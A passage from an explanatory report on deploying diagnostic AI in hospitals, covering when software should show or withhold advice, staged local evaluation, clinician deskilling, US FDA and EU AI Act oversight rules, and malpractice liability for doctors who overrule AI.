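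A filter that hides all of an AI's wrong answers can still do more harm than good. All of PulmoFoundation's errors were in the third of cases where its confidence was lowest. Hiding its answers in those cases would have prevented all 12 switches by pathologists from a right diagnosis to its wrong one. But if the 473 mistakes it helped to correct were spread evenly across all cases, hiding those answers would also have prevented about 158 corrections.

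Withholding AI advice makes more sense when clinicians can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose they accept 60% of the suggestions they initially disagree with, whether or not the suggestions are right. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, clinicians correct 48 mistakes and make 12 new ones, so the software should show the advice. If the AI is right in only 30, they correct 18 and make 42, so the software should hide it. Showing advice breaks even when the AI is right in half of disagreements, or in two thirds if a new error counts as twice as bad as a missed correction. This decision should be based on the AI's accuracy in disagreements, not its overall accuracy, which includes the easy cases where clinicians agree with it.

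Software can also select which disagreements to show clinicians. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* describes a radiology system that predicts whether the radiologist and the AI will disagree and whether the difference matters clinically, then uses these predictions to decide when to show the AI's output. An analysis of past cases at one institution suggested that the system would keep radiologists' workload about the same or reduce it slightly. The researchers hadn't yet measured whether the system makes reports more accurate.

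Letting people ask for advice when they want it is simpler, but it brings back the same trade-off. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who chose not to see the AI's advice made fewer errors when it was wrong but more when it was right, so their overall performance didn't improve.

Hidden advice can also mislead a clinician who doesn't know the software has hidden it. If image-reading software has low confidence about a small clot on the woman's CT scan and doesn't mark it, the radiologist may take the missing mark as a sign that the scan is clear. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that software abstain explicitly when it can't support an answer and give the clinician a way to reach an expert.

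## What does safe deployment require of hospitals, makers and regulators?

Whether software should show or hide doubtful advice depends on how often it is right when clinicians disagree with it. A manufacturer can't supply that figure because it depends on the hospital's patients and staff, so the hospital has to measure it, preferably before the tool can affect anyone's care. One way is to introduce the tool in four stages, starting each only if the results of the previous one were good enough.

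| Stage | What to measure | When to pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool runs unseen on local patients | Share of cases it catches, false alarms per day, how often it is right when it and the clinician disagree | It is right in fewer than half of disagreements, or staff couldn't keep up with the false alarms |
| Small supervised trial | Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected, time per patient | New errors outnumber corrections, or the advice contributes to serious harm |
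| Wider use with a comparison group | Diagnostic errors, patients' outcomes, how often clinicians use the tool | Patients do worse than the comparison group, or no benefit appears by the planned end |
| Routine use with monitoring | The same measures in a sample of cases, plus clinicians' skill without the tool | Accuracy falls below the first-stage limit, or use falls because the advice is poor |

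These limits are examples, and a hospital should set its own before each stage begins, because a disappointing result is easy to excuse once you have seen it. The "fewer than half" limit is the break-even point for clinicians who accept good and bad advice equally often. It is cautious because clinicians who can tell good advice from bad could still benefit from a less accurate tool.

### From silent running to routine use

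Suppose an emergency department silently tests an embolism tool on 250 patients like the 71-year-old woman, and 50 of them have a clot. If the tool flags 45 of the 50, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could be from about 79% to 96%. A small hospital might need many months to see enough patients for even this level of precision.

Running the tool silently also tends to make it look less accurate than it is. If it flags a clot that the doctor never suspected, nobody orders a scan, and the flag is counted as a false alarm. The hospital therefore has to follow up flagged patients whose doctors didn't look for a clot. Someone outside the treating team should also read the flags each day and be able to phone the ward. In the Kenyan clinics, a patient died after AI Consult had raised red alerts that the clinician couldn't see.

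Clinicians first see the software's advice in the small supervised trial. DECIDE-AI, an expert guideline from 2022, sets out what researchers should report about such early trials, including who the users were, when and why they departed from the advice, what errors occurred and how the software changed during the trial. It covers only reporting, so it sets no standard for what result is good enough.

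Suppose a trial includes 300 patients, and in 60 cases either the doctor's first diagnosis or the AI's is right, but not both. The AI is right in 40 of these and the doctor in 20. If the doctors accept 24 of the 40 correct suggestions and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, the tool has corrected 24 mistakes and caused 8. That is a good result, but the 40% rate of accepting wrong advice comes from only 20 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Even if none of the 300 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 100. A trial of this size can detect a bad tool but can't establish that a tool is safe, so a senior clinician should check each decision while there is still time to change it.

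MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, is a good model for the third stage. As Sánchez describes it, the trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. The researchers first checked safety in about 80,000 women and found no sign that detection had declined. Among all 105,934 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading.

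Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. So the researchers also counted cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so AI-supported reading was at least not clearly worse. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Reading mammograms is also a much narrower task than diagnosing the cause of breathlessness.

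Few hospitals could run a trial that large alone, but several could pool their results, or compare diagnostic errors instead of deaths. Randomizing wards or time periods would work better than randomizing individual clinicians, who may carry what they learn from the tool into the comparison group, as probably happened in Kenya.

Monitoring has to continue after the trial because both the tool and the patients change. The same software can become less accurate when a new infection spreads or the hospital starts admitting sicker patients. If the company behind an LLM replaces the model, the hospital should test the new version on stored cases before clinicians see its answers.

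Falling use is harder to interpret because, as with SHAKED in Haifa, it could mean that doctors are tired of the tool or that they have learned when it helps. A hospital can find out by checking the advice nobody opened. If that advice would have corrected mistakes, the problem is how the tool fits into the working day. If not, the doctors were right to ignore it. This check also matters because counts of accepted and rejected advice cover fewer patients as use falls.

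The hospital also has to decide which patients to start with. Darla and colleagues suggest testing a rollout that starts with less seriously ill patients, for whom clinicians trust AI most, and then moves to sicker ones. Mistakes would do less harm in the first group, but clinicians' trust is a poor reason for this order because it doesn't show where the AI is accurate. Good results in patients who mostly recover anyway are also weak evidence of how the AI would perform in intensive care. Ten of the 11 clinicians the researchers interviewed preferred opt-in alerts, which would make a decline in use more likely.

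### Do clinicians lose skill?

Even if a hospital passes all these tests, its clinicians might become worse at diagnosing without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

AI clearly helps while it is running. Sánchez cites two randomized trials in which it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who are used to AI perform without it. The Decoder reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, performed by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The detection rate fell from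 28.4% before the centers introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told *Fortune* that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025).

The main objection is that the study compared two periods instead of randomizing anyone. Detection could also have fallen because of a heavier workload in the second period or a change in the patients, especially if doctors kept the AI for those most likely to have adenomas and did colonoscopies without it on lower-risk patients. Age and sex don't seem to explain the fall, because adjusting for them moved the odds ratio from about 0.73 to 0.69, a slightly larger effect. But that analysis can't rule out other differences between the periods. The study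 also tested only one AI system and only very experienced doctors. Trainees could be affected quite differently, because they might never acquire the skill.

Newer evidence is scarce. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and still relies on this one study for the claim that skills decline, describing it as a signal that needs testing. Sánchez chose sources selectively, so the review could have missed other relevant studies.

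Even if the whole decline is real, hospitals shouldn't necessarily stop using AI. Suppose AI raises detection from 28.4% to 37%, similar to the smaller gain in the randomized trials, while detection without AI falls to 22.4%. Doctors would still find adenomas in more patients overall than before if they had the AI for at least about two fifths of colonoscopies. The decline matters most when the software is down, when a doctor moves to a hospital without it, or when the doctor has to notice what the AI missed.

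The Decoder reports that experts want hospitals to monitor performance and have doctors practise regularly without AI. If doctors did this on patients, about 9 to 14 more patients in every 100 would have no adenoma found, based on the trial figures. Practising on recorded procedures or written cases would avoid this.

Monitoring also needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. It could collect that many for a department but not for an individual doctor.

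### US rules: can the clinician check the reasoning?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't legally binding. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

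1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms and laboratory results.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

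Software that reads the breathless woman's CT scan fails the first criterion, so it is a device. Software that lists possible diagnoses from her symptoms and blood results could be exempt. The FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on software that names a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable and the software meets the other criteria.

The fourth criterion concerns reliance. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and tested the software, and on which patients. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data. In the woman's case, a note that nobody has recorded a leg examination would give her doctor something to check.

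The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails this test because a clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice. It also argues that automation bias increases under time pressure. In its examples, the agency distinguishes a tool for chronic back pain from one for back pain after an injury, and a tool that predicts future heart problems from one that predicts them within 24 hours. Software that lists possible diagnoses could therefore be exempt in a clinic but regulated as a device in an emergency department.

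The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". Another law firm, Cooley, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its claim about time pressure with a single source from 2004. That source is an aeronautics conference paper. Some medical evidence does support the FDA's claim, though, since the pathologists who estimated tumor cells gave the AI more weight when they had only ten seconds.

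A bigger weakness is that the test covers whether a clinician can review the reasoning, but not whether clinicians do so or whether it helps them. Physicians could review CORA's citations, for example, but the citations didn't reliably protect them from its wrong answers.

The guidance also leaves much about LLMs unsettled. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A month earlier, the FDA (2026) had asked for comments on how to regulate such devices. According to Katten, another law firm, the FDA's discussion paper proposes stricter expectations for tools that work more independently or affect more serious decisions. It also proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on doctors' training, and raises the possibility that makers would have to monitor the underlying LLM as well as their own product. The comment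 period ended in October.

### EU rules: awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

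Most diagnostic AI falls under this article. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a medical device containing AI generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which is true of the great majority. The requirement is not due to apply to these devices until 2 August 2028, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it by a year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the technical standards that makers would use to show compliance are mostly unfinished.

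The requirements could still change before then. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), provides for the Commission to limit requirements that duplicate existing product law. It also requires organizations only to support their staff's understanding of AI, where they previously had to ensure it. Taylor Wessing adds that a separate Commission proposal would make medical device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying only in part.

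Article 26 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a nurse who sees that an alert is wrong can't oversee the system if only the doctor may overrule the alert.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), two legal scholars, criticize how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between makers and the organizations that use their systems. They argue that making people aware of the bias doesn't address its causes in a system's design and the setting where people use it. Medical evidence supports this argument, since training didn't fully protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study from flawed advice.

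Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's passage on automation bias mentions under-reliance. A maker could satisfy both with a tool whose correct advice clinicians mostly ignore.

### Is a clinician's review enough?

Both sets of rules rely heavily on the clinician. The US exemption relies on the clinician most, because it replaces the regulator's review with the possibility of review by a clinician.

There are good reasons to rely on clinicians. They can examine the patient, so they may know of signs, such as a swollen calf, that the software has no record of. They can also recognize extreme mistakes, as most doctors did with the dangerous doses in the Imperial College simulation. If something goes wrong, a person is accountable to the patient for the decision.

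The lung pathology trial is the strongest evidence against relying on clinician review alone. If we treat the pathologists as reviewers of PulmoFoundation's answers, they reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong, but the wrong one in 344 readings where it was right.

These results differ partly because a dangerously high dose is easier to spot than an error on a difficult slide. Review works best when the mistake is obvious or the clinician has information the AI lacks. Doctors are most likely to want help when the case is difficult and they have the same information as the AI, but review works worst in those cases.

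Clinician review isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself. A hospital that relies on it should know how many of the tool's errors its clinicians catch and how many new ones they introduce, and the supervised trial can give a first estimate of both. The hospital also has to give them enough time to review the tool's advice. A doctor with 30 patients and two minutes for each alert may sign off on the advice without properly reviewing it.

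### Who gets the blame?

Clinicians may also follow an AI because overruling it is legally risky. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented mock jurors with malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, and in the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

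Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in one case and 78.7% in another when the AI had flagged the disease but the radiologist had missed it. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the disease. They were also less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they knew the AI's error rate.

The error rate matters because a jury sees only the cases that went badly. Suppose radiologists overrule 1,000 AI flags that look like false alarms, and 20 of them turn out to be real cancers. The radiologists were right 98% of the time, but any lawsuit will come from one of the 20. Jurors who don't know about the other 980 may well think overruling the AI was careless.

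A radiologist who expects this has a reason to order a follow-up scan for every flag, because a missed cancer is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a needless scan. Bernstein warns of this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and worries patients. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study already felt this pressure.

The pressure to defer to AI may help clinicians who defer too little, like the lung pathologists. But the fear of a lawsuit is the same whether the AI is good or bad, so it can't make clinicians more selective about when to defer. It could even discourage some from consulting an LLM, since a doctor who never consults one leaves no record of disagreeing with it.

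Mock jurors don't hear a full trial, and Bettelheim reports that few precedents show what real courts will do. Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, if the doctor has time for it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that people consistently hold doctors more liable than the AI's maker, the hospital that bought it or the regulator.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

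As Bettelheim describes it, the liability shield would most clearly help a doctor who followed bad advice. It might not help the radiologists in Bernstein's cases, who caused harm by overruling an AI that was right. A shield that covered only doctors who follow the AI would give doctors another reason to defer to it. The disclosure rule might do more for doctors who disagree with the AI, because it could give their lawyers an error rate to show the jury. The rule would help most if makers had to report how often their product is right when clinicians disagree with it, since a low overall error rate could make a doctor who overruled the AI look worse.
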